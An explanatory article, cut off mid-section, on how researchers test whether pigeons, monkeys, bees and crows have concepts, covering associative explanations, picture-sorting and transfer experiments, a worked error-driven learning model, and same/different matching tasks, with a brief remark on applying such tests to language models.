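# How to test whether a creature without language has concepts, and whether language models pass the same tests

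## What a test for concepts has to show

A concept is a reusable mental representation of a kind, a property or a relation, such as tree, red or same. It is more than a fixed response to how things look, sound or smell. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who thinks that birds fly. That person uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in a different thought. Psychologists can ask adult humans about their concepts, but they must infer from behaviour whether pigeons, monkeys and bees have any. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of mental capacities across species, have devised tests for this, and philosophers have argued about what the tests prove.

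The wider question of whether animals think is much older. René Descartes took their lack of language as a good reason to believe that they do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*. Charles Darwin held that the human mind differs from the minds of the higher animals in degree, not in kind. In the twentieth century the behaviourists discouraged all talk of mental states in animals. When their influence declined, such talk came back, along with the old worry that people read human thoughts into creatures that do not have them. In response, the philosopher Colin Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser (1991) asked in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* what kind of behaviour would make it plausible that an animal has a concept. They began with a distinction on which most later work depends.

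### Responding to Xs and representing something as an X

Recognizing an X is different from recognizing something as an X. A creature recognizes Xs if it can tell them apart from other things, even by a property that merely happens to go along with being an X where the creature lives. To recognize something as an X, the creature needs a representation of Xs that is separate from the features by which it spots them.

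Allen and Hauser give an example about people. A distributor is the part of an older petrol engine that sends the spark to each cylinder in turn. Distributors look broadly alike, so someone who knows nothing about engines can learn to pick them out of a pile of parts by shape. He might sort the whole pile correctly without knowing what a distributor does, and Allen and Hauser would not say that he has the concept. Once he learns what distributors are for, he can accept a part with an unfamiliar shape because it does the job, and he may be able to reject a distributor-shaped object that does not.

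The shape-sorter's problem is that shape is all the information he has. Being fooled by a good dummy doesn't show that he lacks the concept, since a dummy might fool a mechanic too. People can also hold false general beliefs about a thing and still have a concept of it. On the theories of reference that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles, when it occurs in joints, is still thinking about arthritis.

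Allen and Hauser's other example, taken from the entomologist E. O. Wilson's description, is the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*. When a worker has been dead for a day or more, the first sister to find the corpse examines it briefly with her antennae, picks it up and carries it to the refuse pile. The ants do the same with bits of paper that carry a chemical extract of corpses. If an experimenter daubs oleic acid, a product of decay, on a live nestmate or on almost any object without an offensive smell of its own, the ants carry that to the refuse pile too.

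In an undisturbed nest, the dead ants and nothing else smell of oleic acid, so it is fair to say that the ants recognize dead nestmates. But they do not recognize them as dead, because only the smell guides their behavior. An observer could not have learned this just by watching the nest; an experimenter had to put oleic acid on something that was not a dead ant.

People treat many different signs as evidence of death, and they change their minds about which signs to trust. Since the arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they have treated a missing pulse as evidence of death but no longer as proof. Someone who has once mistaken a drugged, motionless person for dead will be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser conclude that an animal with a concept should be able to use information it got in one way to guide its behaviour in quite different situations, and to revise what it takes as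 evidence.

They illustrated each with a thought experiment. Vervet monkey mothers recognize the distress calls of their own infants and look towards the sound. Suppose an infant has died and experimenters play a recording of its call from a hidden loudspeaker. If the mother looks up as she always did, we can't tell whether she knows that the infant is dead. If she becomes agitated and searches, she may think that the infant is nearby, or the call may have surprised her. The most interesting outcome is no response. A mother who merely thought her infant missing ought to search, so a quick end to her usual response suggests that she has registered the loss as final. Allen and Hauser admit that this evidence is weak, because a monkey that does nothing may not have heard the call or may have been busy.

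In the other experiment, a drug makes one animal look dead, and its companions see it revive. The experimenters later drug the same animal again, and then a different one. The strongest evidence of a concept would be that the companions stop treating the drugged animal as dead in both cases but still respond normally to an animal they saw killed. If they change their behaviour only towards the first animal, the result is hard to interpret, since they may just have learned that this individual only appears to die. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that both designs raise practical and ethical difficulties.

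### The associative explanation

The ants' response to oleic acid is instinctive, but laboratory animals usually learn to sort things during the experiment, where they get food for right choices. Every test must therefore rule out an associative explanation, in which learned links between cues, responses and rewards produce the behaviour without any concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two common forms of associative learning. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has regularly occurred with another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the taste of food without training, and after enough pairings of food with a bell, they salivated at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, an action becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. A cat in a puzzle box tries many things until one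 happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it does that thing sooner.

Links of this kind can produce sorting that looks like the use of a concept. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing pictures of trees. It may come to favour green and branching shapes because they have gone together with food. It will then choose many pictures of trees that it has never seen, since they contain the same kinds of shapes. So sorting well, even with new pictures, is not by itself evidence that the animal is using a concept rather than a link.

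By convention, anyone who claims that an animal has a concept bears the burden of proof. The philosopher Cameron Buckner finds in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* that comparative psychologists have long treated a cognitive explanation as legitimate only after they have dealt with the associative ones. The habit goes back to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose rule of 1894, now known as Morgan's Canon, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. His example was Tony, a fox terrier who got out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may only have come to associate that spot with getting into the road, even though he looked as if he understood the latch.

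The convention is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) sets out much of the case against it. Different kinds of simplicity can conflict. It may be simpler to credit an ape with a modest learning mechanism, or simpler to suppose that apes and humans inherited the same capacity from a common ancestor. In the argument over whether chimpanzees understand what others can see, both sides claimed to have the simpler theory. Researchers sometimes call the associative explanation the null hypothesis, as if it were like the statistical assumption that a treatment has no effect. Statisticians give that assumption special standing for reasons built into the design of experiments, and those reasons don't apply to a choice between two theories of how an animal thinks. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth gives a better argument for starting with association, which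 is that associative learning is very widespread among animals and so is more likely to be at work in any given one.

A person can judge a claim about concepts without settling this argument. An associative explanation is possible for nearly every trained animal, so even someone who doesn't favour it from the outset has to rule it out. They can do this by stating both explanations in enough detail that they predict different behaviour, then observing which behaviour occurs.

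### Evidence for a concept and a definition of one

If an animal behaves as the concept explanation predicts but the associative explanation does not, does it follow that the animal has the concept? Allen later returned to this question alone in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He proposed a three-part approach that depends on whether an animal can detect its own sorting errors, and that requires no language. He offered his conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as an account of what it is to have one.

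He compared the conditions to blood on a murder suspect's socks. If the police find the victim's blood there, they have good reason to think that the suspect is the murderer, even though a person can commit murder without getting blood on his socks, or get blood on them without killing anybody. In the same way, the conditions are useful evidence that an animal has a concept, but they don't define having one, because an animal could meet them and lack the concept, or have the concept and fail them.

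The comparison is weak in one respect. Detectives know what murder is before they look at any socks, but nobody has an equally settled idea of what it would be for a creature without language to have a concept. Allen's conditions are one way of spelling out that idea. He also argues that only an internal representation that deserves to be called a concept can explain an animal's ability to detect its errors. This claim is stronger than the comparison allows, because it comes close to a sufficient condition for having a concept, which is part of what a definition supplies. So his proposal is at least partly a definition.

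The objection seems right, but the conditions are still useful. Experiments can test whether a monkey sorts reliably and catches its own mistakes. Whether doing both shows that the monkey has a concept depends on what the word "concept" should cover, and no further experiment on the monkey will answer that.

### Lenient and demanding senses of the word

Writers differ widely on what counts as a concept. Experimental psychologists often use the term broadly. Zentall, Wasserman, Lazareva and colleagues (2008) count as concepts classes whose members share visible attributes, classes whose members share only a learned association, and classes defined by a relation between items. On this usage a learned association can be what makes a class a concept, whereas other writers treat it as a rival explanation that rules a concept out. Many philosophers and psychologists require that a concept can be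 used in thinking as well as in perception, which excludes some representations that sort things into categories well. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l*, but they don't need a representation of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought.

Many theorists also require that concepts recombine freely, a requirement that the philosopher Gareth Evans stated precisely in his Generality Constraint. Elisabeth Camp thinks some animals meet a standard of this kind, because they can recombine their representations systematically and use them when the things represented are absent. Other philosophers hold that animals think without concepts. Robert Brandom holds that using a concept means taking part in an exchange of reasons between speakers, and that the user must know what follows from applying the concept and what would count as evidence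 against it. Donald Davidson held that only a creature with language can have concepts.

In *The Scope of the Conceptual*, Laurence and Margolis (2012) review ten of the main arguments about where the conceptual begins and find almost as many ways of drawing the line. They warn that one can always choose a standard that one's own group meets and others fail. For example, a rule that concept users must be able to play chess would separate some people from all other animals, but it would be arbitrary. They advise choosing the distinction that explains the most about how minds work.

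Anyone judging whether a creature has a concept therefore has to specify which sense of the word they mean. A monkey that has learned to pick out photographs of people, and does equally well with photographs it has never seen, has a concept of a person in the lenient sense. Its success doesn't show whether it could use that representation in any other thought, and on Brandom's or Davidson's view it has no concept of a person whatever it does with photographs. The dispute is still partly about facts. Researchers who use the lenient sense usually want the concept to explain something. They might say, for instance, that the monkey chose a picture because it took the thing in it to be a person. If the monkey has only learned to link skin colour with food, that explanation is false, however leniently we use the word "concept".

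### The tests, and the subjects who can talk

Four tests recur in the literature.

- In a sorting test, the experimenter checks whether the subject responds differently, and reliably so, to members and non-members of a category; psychologists call this discrimination.
- In a transfer test, the subject meets items that it never saw in training, and the experimenter either gives no reward for right answers or scores the first trial only, so that the subject cannot learn the answers on the spot.
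- In a test of error detection, the experimenter looks for signs that the subject has registered a mistake in its own sorting without anyone telling it.
- In a test of recombination, the experimenter checks whether the subject can take the parts of thoughts it already has and put them together in new ways.

The ants are a useful check on the first two. They reliably sort corpses from other objects, and they respond the same way to paper or anything else that carries the acid, even if it is new to them. A transfer test is therefore informative only if the new items lack the old cue.

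Researchers now also apply these tests to language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical connections. Engineers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It replies to a user by producing a likely continuation, a small piece at a time, based on patterns it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Animals are hard to test for concepts because they cannot say what they represent. A language model can say what a distributor is and how to tell that an ant is dead, but its training text is full of such explanations, so a correct one is weak evidence on its own that the model represents anything as a distributor or as dead.

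## Sorting pictures into categories, and sorting new pictures

Psychologists usually run the sorting test and the transfer test in one experiment, using photographs. The method goes back to 1964, when Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph contained people. Most later studies have also used pigeons, because birds, like primates, have very good eyesight.

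### The procedure, and what each step guards against

1. The experimenters choose a category. They tend to choose one that people recognize at once but cannot define by a simple physical property, such as trees. If the category were red circles, an animal could succeed by responding to one colour.
2. They collect pictures. The members of the category should differ widely in size, distance, angle and lighting, so that no single colour or outline picks them out. The other pictures should include near misses, which have some of the obvious features of the category but don't belong to it. In some experiments each scene appears twice, once with a member of the category in it and once without, so that the scenery is no help to the animal.
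3. They train the animal with food. In a go/no-go task there is one key, and pecking it earns food only when the picture shows a member. In a forced-choice task there is a key for each category, and the animal gets food for choosing the right one. The order of the pictures changes from session to session, since an animal could otherwise learn the order.
4. They measure how differently the animal responds to members and non-members. In a forced-choice task they can compare the percentage correct with the percentage that guessing would give. In a go/no-go task they compare rates of pecking, and there the food causes a difficulty: a bird that has just been fed during a picture has learned that this picture pays. The experimenters should count only the pecks that came before the food.
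5. They test the animal on pictures that it has never seen, to find out whether it has merely memorized the old ones.

Pigeons can memorize individual photographs when they have to. In 1988, Edward Wasserman and colleagues gave pigeons a forced-choice task with four keys and 80 photographs, 20 from each of four categories. For some birds, each key went with one category. For others, the experimenters assigned photographs to keys at random, so the birds had to memorize individual pictures. *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2010) reports that the birds with real categories reached almost 80 per cent correct. The birds with random sets learned much more slowly and reached about 40 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

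### Trees, water and one woman

*Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) describes three go/no-go experiments with eleven pigeons, each of which took part in only one. The rewarded pictures contained a tree or part of a tree in one experiment, water in another, and in the third a particular woman who was photographed over about a year. The tree experiment used 1,840 different pictures, the water experiment 1,760, and the woman experiment 1,600, with half rewarded in each.

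Cable took the photographs in New England in all four seasons. The trees were near or far, in plain view or partly hidden, and often not at the centre of the picture. The water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles. Many of the pictures without water showed things that were shiny, smooth or blue, and some showed snow or ice. The experimenters left out shrubs and bushes to avoid borderline cases. Many photographs appeared in more than one experiment, and a picture that brought food in one often brought none in another. It is therefore unlikely that an accidental feature of the photographs revealed which ones brought food.

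Each day a pigeon saw 80 pictures, one at a time, for 10 to 90 seconds each. Pecking during a rewarded picture produced food at unpredictable moments, every 30 seconds on average. Pecking during an unrewarded picture produced no food, and the picture stayed on until the bird had gone ten seconds without a peck. For most sessions the computer drew the 80 pictures from a pool of 500 to 700, so the birds saw many of them repeatedly. After about 75 sessions, Herrnstein and colleagues ran ten sessions in which every picture was new.

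Some pigeons pecked much faster than others, and most changed speed during a session, so the raw rates are hard to compare. Herrnstein and colleagues instead ranked each session's pictures by how fast the bird had pecked at them. From the ranks they calculated *p*, an estimate of the chance that the bird pecked faster at a rewarded picture than at an unrewarded one. With 40 pictures of each kind, there are 1,600 ways to pair a rewarded picture with an unrewarded one, and *p* is the proportion of these pairs in which the rewarded picture ranks higher. A perfect sorter would score 1, and a bird that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score about 0.5.

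On new pictures, the birds' typical scores averaged 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. A score of 0.85 means that the rewarded picture ranked higher in 1,360 of the 1,600 pairs. Of 108 sessions with new pictures, 103 were clearly better than chance. The scores were no lower than in the training sessions that mixed old pictures with new. Pecking at the new pictures could bring food, but the scores counted only pecks made before the first food on each picture, so food from a picture could not have influenced the pecks counted for it. The scores also depend on how obscure the chosen photographs were, so the higher score for trees doesn't show that trees are easier for pigeons.

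### What the errors can show

Unlike a high score, an animal's mistakes may show which property of the pictures it is using, because the pictures that fool it should have that property in common.

Most of the pigeons trained on trees correctly rejected a stalk of celery and a vine climbing a cement wall. Most of those trained on the woman rejected a picture of her husband wearing her scarf. The pictures that fooled most of the birds were usually hard for people too, such as one in which the trees were only just visible, or one of a leaf lying under water near a shoreline. One error looks more like a result of association. At least three of the four pigeons trained on the woman pecked fast at a picture of her child without her. The child had sometimes appeared beside her in the rewarded pictures, so the birds may have linked the child with food. They may instead have pecked because the child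 looked like her, and a single photograph can't show which explanation is right.

Herrnstein and colleagues also used difficulty to check whether their equipment was giving the pigeons cues, such as a flicker of light or the sound of a switch that differed between rewarded and unrewarded pictures. From photographs the birds had never seen, they picked one set that they themselves found easy and one that they found hard. A bird relying on such cues should do equally well on both. Nine of the eleven pigeons fell to roughly chance level on the hard set. One pigeon trained on pictures of water, for example, scored 0.88 on the easy pictures and 0.59 on the hard ones. But another pigeon scored nearly the same on both, so the check does not rule out that it used such cues. Only four of the eleven did better than usual on the easy set, and two birds that had just struggled with the hard pictures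 failed the easy ones as well. Pigeons and people agreed to some extent about which pictures were difficult, but they may not have been using the same categories.

In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. All seven then sorted new slides at better than chance the first time they saw them. The monkeys had seen between 20 and 100 examples before they could do this. Three of them also did well on a different collection of slides, so their success did not depend on one set of photographs.

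The monkeys had passed by the usual standard, and D'Amato and Van Sant claimed to have evidence that the monkeys had a concept of a person. But according to Allen and Hauser, the two experimenters admitted that their experiments could not distinguish the use of a concept from stimulus generalization, in which an animal responds to a new thing because it resembles an old one. The experimenters also doubted that more experiments of the same kind would help, partly because nobody was sure what a concept was.

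Errors are stronger evidence that an animal isn't using a concept than that it is. If a monkey chooses pictures that contain no person but contain a colour common in pictures of people, the colour probably guided it. If its errors look sensible to us, it may be using a concept of a person, or it may be using a set of visible features that overlaps heavily with the features we use.

### Sorting by shared features

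An animal might sort pictures using only learned links between features and food. In the simplest theory of this kind, trees have some feature in common and the pigeon responds to it. Herrnstein and colleagues thought this theory was hopeless, because their pigeons recognized trees that were not green, or not leafy, or not upright, and rejected other things that were green, leafy, or upright. No visible feature seemed necessary or sufficient for being a tree. The researchers compared the category to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which the members overlap in many ways but no single feature is common to all of them.

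This is a good argument against a single defining feature, but not against the idea that many features each count for a little. Soto and Wasserman's model works this way. It treats each picture as a collection of features. Pictures from the same category are more likely to share features than pictures from different categories, but no feature has to be present in every picture in a category. Each feature has a strength, which is how strongly it is linked to the response. When the animal sees a picture, the strengths of the picture's features add up, and the higher the total, the more likely the animal is to respond.

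The strengths change according to a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain Pavlovian conditioning:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the features present)

The outcome is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. The part in brackets is the error, the gap between what the animal got and what the features led it to expect. The larger the error, the more the strengths change, and when there is no error the animal learns nothing. Psychologists call this error-driven learning.

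Suppose a pigeon sees four different tree pictures, one after another, and gets food each time. Each picture has one feature that it shares with the others and one of its own. All strengths start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2. (Soto and Wasserman used much lower rates.)

| Picture | Total before food | Error | Added to each feature present | Shared feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
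| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The shared feature gains on every trial, but each picture's own feature gains only once. If the pigeon now sees a fifth tree picture, its total is already 0.59, although it has never seen that picture. A new picture without the shared feature has a total of zero. To turn totals into behaviour, Soto and Wasserman use this formula for go/no-go tasks, where V is the total and 0.5 stands for the value of doing anything else:

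chance of responding = e^(3V) / (e^(3V) + e^(3 × 0.5))

The pigeon's chance of responding is then 0.57 for the new tree and 0.18 for the other new picture. After four trials, it has sorted two new pictures correctly using only a few numbers attached to features.

The same arithmetic explains why pigeons trained on fewer pictures learn them faster but do worse on new ones. Suppose another pigeon sees one tree picture four times. The shared feature and the picture's own feature always occur together, so they divide the gains equally and each reaches 0.44. This bird does better than the first on its training picture, with a total of 0.87, but worse on a new tree, with 0.44. Wasserman and his colleague Bhatt had found this pattern in real pigeons that learned four categories from 1, 4 or 12 photographs of each. The birds took about five daily sessions to reach 70 per cent correct with one photograph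 per category, and more than twenty with twelve. But on new photographs, the birds trained with one were only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while those trained with twelve were above 55 per cent.

The rule can also handle near misses. Suppose the shared feature is greenness, which has a value of 0.59, and the next picture shows celery and is not followed by food. The error is minus 0.59, so greenness drops by 0.12 to 0.47, and the celery's own feature drops from zero to minus 0.12. Over further trials of trees with food and celery without, the food restores the value of greenness, while the celery's own feature falls further below zero. Eventually the pigeon pecks at green trees and not at green celery.

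Soto and Wasserman also tested whether errors drive the learning. In *Missing the forest for the trees*, they first trained one group of pigeons to tell individual photographs apart. These birds did well from the start of the categorization task, so they made few errors from which to learn what the members of a category had in common. They later sorted new pictures much worse than a control group did. This result supports the model more strongly than the other results do, because it follows from the error rule and would be surprising if the birds simply saw what kind of thing was in each photograph.

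Soto and Wasserman generated the model's features at random, rather than extracting them from the photographs, and assumed that members of a category share more of them. Their simulations therefore show that shared features would be enough to produce the behaviour, but not which features the pigeons used. Other experimenters have altered the features of photographs directly. In *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of such work, Soto and Wasserman (2014) conclude that many features influence a pigeon's choices at once, and that adding up their effects predicts its performance well.

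### Whether the pigeons respond to the things in the pictures

Later experiments suggest that pigeons can sort pictures by whether they contain people, and not only by patches of colour or the general look of the scene. In 1987, Edwards and Honig trained pigeons with photographs of various scenes and photographs of the same scenes with people in them. The birds could not use the scenery to work out which pictures led to food, yet they quickly learned to peck when there were people. Aust and Huber trained pigeons in a similar way and then put people on backgrounds that had previously meant no food. The birds responded to the people, including people they had never seen, and not to the background.

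Both experiments also produced results that favour the feature account. When Edwards and Honig gave food for the empty scenes instead, the pigeons learned as slowly as birds that had to memorize the pictures one by one. An animal with a concept of a person might be expected to use it whether food came with the people or with the empty scenes. The error-driven model can explain the difference, because the features that people share can gain strength quickly only if food comes when people are present. Aust and Huber found that pigeons trained on people also responded to dolls, apes and monkeys, other mammals, and birds, and that how much they responded depended on how many features these shared with people.

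Another experiment from 1988 provides evidence on whether pigeons group pictures by kind themselves or only learn the experimenter's categories to get food. Wasserman and colleagues assigned the photographs of one category to two of four keys, and the photographs of a second category to the other two. A bird could do best only by memorizing the key for each photograph. The pigeons first learned which pair of keys went with which category, although choosing by category alone is right only half the time and so gets them less food. They learned the individual photographs later.

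Herrnstein and colleagues had already argued that something inborn steers pigeons towards the categories that people use. They meant that any set of examples is compatible with countless categories, and that pigeons and people tend to settle on similar ones. They did not mean that pigeons are born with each category, which would be absurd for a category such as one particular woman. The preference for grouping by kind fits this view. It also fits the error-driven model, which reproduces the order in which the birds learned because the shared features gain strength soonest.

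The best evidence that pigeons have concepts comes from experiments in which visual similarity can't explain the result. Experimenters taught birds to give the same response to two categories that look quite different. When the birds then learned something new about members of one category, they applied it to members of the other without further training. Soto and Wasserman infer in their review that the birds had formed a single representation of both. A representation that lets a bird extend new information in this way is closer to a concept than a list of features is. But the two categories were united by the response the birds had been taught, so the result doesn't show that the pigeons represented either one as a kind of thing in the world.

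### What success with new pictures supports

An animal that correctly sorts new photographs has not just memorized the old ones. If the category's members vary and some non-members closely resemble them, the animal is also not relying on a single obvious cue such as greenness. Its success supports the claim that it has learned something that holds, more or less, across the category, which is already a concept in the lenient sense. But an animal that sorts by features should also pass the test.

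Allen and Hauser accept that the pigeons recognize trees, but deny that the experiments show them recognizing anything *as* a tree. A family resemblance among shapes is enough to guide the sorting, as it is for the person who can pick out distributors without knowing what they do. Allen and Hauser leave open that pigeons may have the concept of a tree. Herrnstein and colleagues write in their results section that all three experiments "demonstrated a concept involving a class of natural objects", so Allen and Hauser are not quite right that they hardly use the word "concept" outside their title, and then only about human beings.

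Herrnstein and colleagues thought the birds' behaviour was better described by saying what the pictures show than by describing the pictures themselves. This may well be true, but a description can fit an animal's behaviour without naming its cause, as the word "dead" fits what the harvester ants usually carry to the refuse pile. To go further, an experimenter would have to show that the pigeon can use what it has learned about trees when the usual features are missing.

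Some experimenters have therefore chosen categories whose members look less alike. In *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla*, Vonk (2013) describes an experiment by Roberts and Mazmanian in which pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people had to tell photographs of kingfishers from other birds, birds from other animals, and animals from everything else. The people found every level easy, but the pigeons and monkeys had trouble telling birds from other animals. Vonk's subjects, four orangutans and a gorilla, did better. They matched photographs of different species from the same class at rates above chance, although she had tried to choose species that looked unlike each other, such as a stingray and a blenny. She expected the apes to rely on visible features, not on any knowledge of biology.

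Wang's more recent *Visual Categorization* similarly reports that monkeys applied many rules to new images, such as the rule that separates living from non-living things, but failed with rules that depend on human culture. In this respect they behaved more like artificial neural networks trained only on images than like people. Members of a category based on human convention may have no shared appearance for a monkey to learn. Sameness also lacks a shared appearance, since a pair of identical shoes need not look anything like a pair of identical cups.

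## Recognizing a relation in items that look nothing alike

Sameness is a relational concept, meaning that its instances share a relation but need not look alike, so it is a stricter test of transfer than the concept of a tree. An animal that has learned to link visual features with food can use those links to pick out trees in new photographs, but they won't help it transfer what it learned from pairs of identical shoes to pairs of identical cups.

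Linking single pictures to answers helps an animal little even during training. Suppose an experimenter makes pairs from a set of eight pictures and shows as many same pairs as different pairs. Each picture then appears about equally often in both kinds of pair, so no single picture predicts the right answer. The animal can still succeed by memorizing every pair, but that won't help it with two pictures it has never seen.

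Relations can also hold between relations. Zentall and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees two objects and must choose, from two other pairs, the pair whose members are related in the same way. They treat this as a form of analogy.

### The two standard tasks

In a same/different task, the animal reports whether two items match.

1. The experimenter shows two pictures at once, such as two apples, or an apple and a duck.
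2. The animal has two possible responses. In one version it touches the lower picture if the two are the same, and a white rectangle if they are different.
3. During training, only correct responses bring food.
4. In the transfer test both pictures are new, and each appears only once.

Relational matching-to-sample builds on identity matching, a simpler task in which the animal sees one item, the sample, and chooses the identical item from two others. In the relational task, the sample is a pair of items.

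1. The animal sees a sample pair, which is either two identical items (AA) or two different ones (EF).
2. It also sees two further pairs, one identical and one different. None of their items appears in the sample.
3. If the sample is AA, the animal should choose BB and not CD. If the sample is EF, it should choose GH and not JJ.

An animal can't solve this task by matching appearances, because neither pair contains anything from the sample. An animal that prefers pairs of identical items will be right only half the time, because the correct choice depends on the sample.

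Some researchers require more than an above-chance score on new items. In one experiment that Zentall and colleagues describe, pigeons sorted pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, and scored 81 per cent on old pictures and 64 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Such a drop is unsurprising with picture categories, since a new cat only partly resembles the old ones. A drop is hard to interpret in a test of sameness, because an animal that judges by the relation should do as well with new pictures as with old ones. If it does worse, it may be using the relation on some trials and resemblance on others, or it may not be using the relation at all.

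### How many pictures pigeons and monkeys need

Jeffrey Katz, Anthony Wright and colleagues applied this stricter standard to rhesus monkeys, capuchins and pigeons. Researchers had tried for about thirty years to teach pigeons to judge pairs of pictures, but at best the birds' learning transferred only partly to new pictures. Katz and Wright suspected that the birds had seen too few pictures, so they varied the number.

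The researchers began with eight pictures, which make 64 pairs, 8 of them same and 56 different. Each session had 100 trials, half with same pairs and half with different pairs. When an animal was accurate enough, they ran six test sessions in which 10 of the 100 trials showed new pictures. They then kept doubling the set until the monkeys had trained with 128 pictures and the pigeons with 1,024, and they tested transfer to new pictures at every set size except 16.

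After training with eight pictures, the pigeons did not transfer what they had learned to new pairs. All three species did better as the sets grew. The monkeys were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones once they had trained with 128, and the pigeons once they had trained with 256. Eight pictures make only 64 pairs, which an animal can memorize, but 256 pictures make 65,536, so judging the relation becomes much easier than memorizing the pairs.

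A control group of pigeons kept training with the original eight pictures and took the same transfer tests at the same points. They never transferred, so neither the extra training nor the tests can explain why the other birds improved. Katz and Wright also found little or no correlation between an animal's success with new pictures and people's ratings of how similar those pictures were to the old ones. This counts against the idea that the animals generalized by resemblance, if pigeons and monkeys see resemblance roughly as people do.

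Wright had already shown that a pigeon can learn to match from very few pictures if it has to pay attention to the sample. Using cartoons of an apple, a duck and grapes, he made twelve identity-matching displays, trained each pigeon on six of them, and tested it on the other six and on displays of new cartoons. The two tests distinguish between several things a pigeon might have learned:

| What the pigeon learned | Other displays of the same cartoons | Displays of new cartoons |
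|---|---|---|
| The look of each whole display | Fails | Fails |
| A rule for each cartoon, such as "if duck, choose duck" | Passes | Fails |
| To choose whatever matches the sample | Passes | Passes |

Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all had learned what whole displays looked like. Pigeons that had to peck it 20 times before the choices appeared had learned to match, and were as accurate with new cartoons as with the three they knew. So a pigeon that fails to transfer to new items may be able to match but have found another way to get the food.

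### Bees in a maze

The bee experiments used only two stimuli at a time. In *The concepts of ‘sameness’ and ‘difference’ in an insect*, Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett (2001) trained free-flying honeybees to enter a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. Each bee passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. Further in, one arm of the maze displayed a blue disc and the other a yellow one, and the sugar water was in the arm that matched the sample. The sample changed between visits, and the sugar water moved between the arms at random.

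After 60 trials, the bees trained with colours saw black-and-white gratings for the first time, with no sugar for either choice. If the grating at the entrance was vertical, they tended to choose the vertical one inside. Bees trained with gratings or odours also transferred the matching rule to colours. Other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample, and they transferred that rule too. The bees chose correctly about 75 per cent of the time with both the training stimuli and new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

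The bees learned to match one smell with another, and then matched one colour with another. Features of the training smells can't explain this, because smells and colours have no features in common. But a bee would also pass if it had learned to approach whatever it had just encountered.

Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, answers one version of this objection. Some critics had attributed the matching to flower constancy, a foraging bee's habit of staying with one kind of flower as long as it provides food. Giurfa replies that the habit depends on food, and the bees never got food at the sample. Flower constancy also would not explain how bees learn to choose the stimulus that differs. He also argues that associative learning is specific to the stimuli used in training, so it cannot produce transfer to new ones.

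This last argument fails if the cue is repetition itself. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a small simulated circuit that learns the bees' task using that cue. The circuit is based on the mushroom bodies, the parts of a bee's brain that combine information from different senses. When a bee meets the same stimulus a second time, cells there respond up to 50 per cent less, and the effect lasts for several minutes.

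Suppose that these cells give a total response of 100 to something new and 50 to something they have just responded to. A neuron that fires only when the total exceeds 75 will then fire when the bee faces a target that differs from the sample, but not when the target matches. In the model, this neuron inhibits the command to approach. In training to match, the inhibition gets stronger whenever the bee approaches a target that differs from the sample and finds no sugar, until the bee mostly approaches targets that match. In training to choose the different target, sugar weakens the inhibition, and the bee comes to prefer what is new. Because the neuron responds to novelty and not to any particular colour or pattern, the learned preference carries over to stimuli the bee has never met.

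Cope and colleagues' simulated bees learned at about the same rate as real bees, and they transferred both rules. In the model, the bee links an action to whether a stimulus has just occurred. Any stimulus can provide this cue, so transfer from smells to colours is not evidence against this explanation.

A different experiment is harder to explain with the circuit. Giurfa describes bees that learned to match displays by the number of items in them. They saw two or three items at the entrance to a tunnel, and inside they chose the display with the same number, even when the items were new in colour, shape and arrangement. They sometimes failed with four. The correct display did not look like the sample, so a weaker response to a repeated look would not identify it. The circuit would need cells that respond to number, whatever the items look like, and respond less when the number is repeated.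 Such cells would bring the bee nearer to representing something the two displays have in common, though number is only one respect in which things can be the same.

### Two crows with no training in relational matching

Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, gave two hooded crows the relational task without training them on it. The crows had learned identity matching, in which they chose the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number of items. They had then matched cards by size well without training on size.

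In the test, a tray slid into the cage with the sample card in the middle and a covered cup on each side. Each cover showed a pair of shapes, and the crow chose by uncovering a cup. Each session had 36 identity trials, in which one pair matched the sample exactly and the crow got mealworms only for choosing that pair. Another 12 relational trials were mixed in. For example, the sample might be two circles, with two crosses on one cup and a square and a triangle on the other. The crow got mealworms whichever cup it chose on these trials, so it couldn't learn the answer from the reward. Smirnova and colleagues ran eight sessions with pairs that were the same or different in size, then eight for shape and eight for colour.

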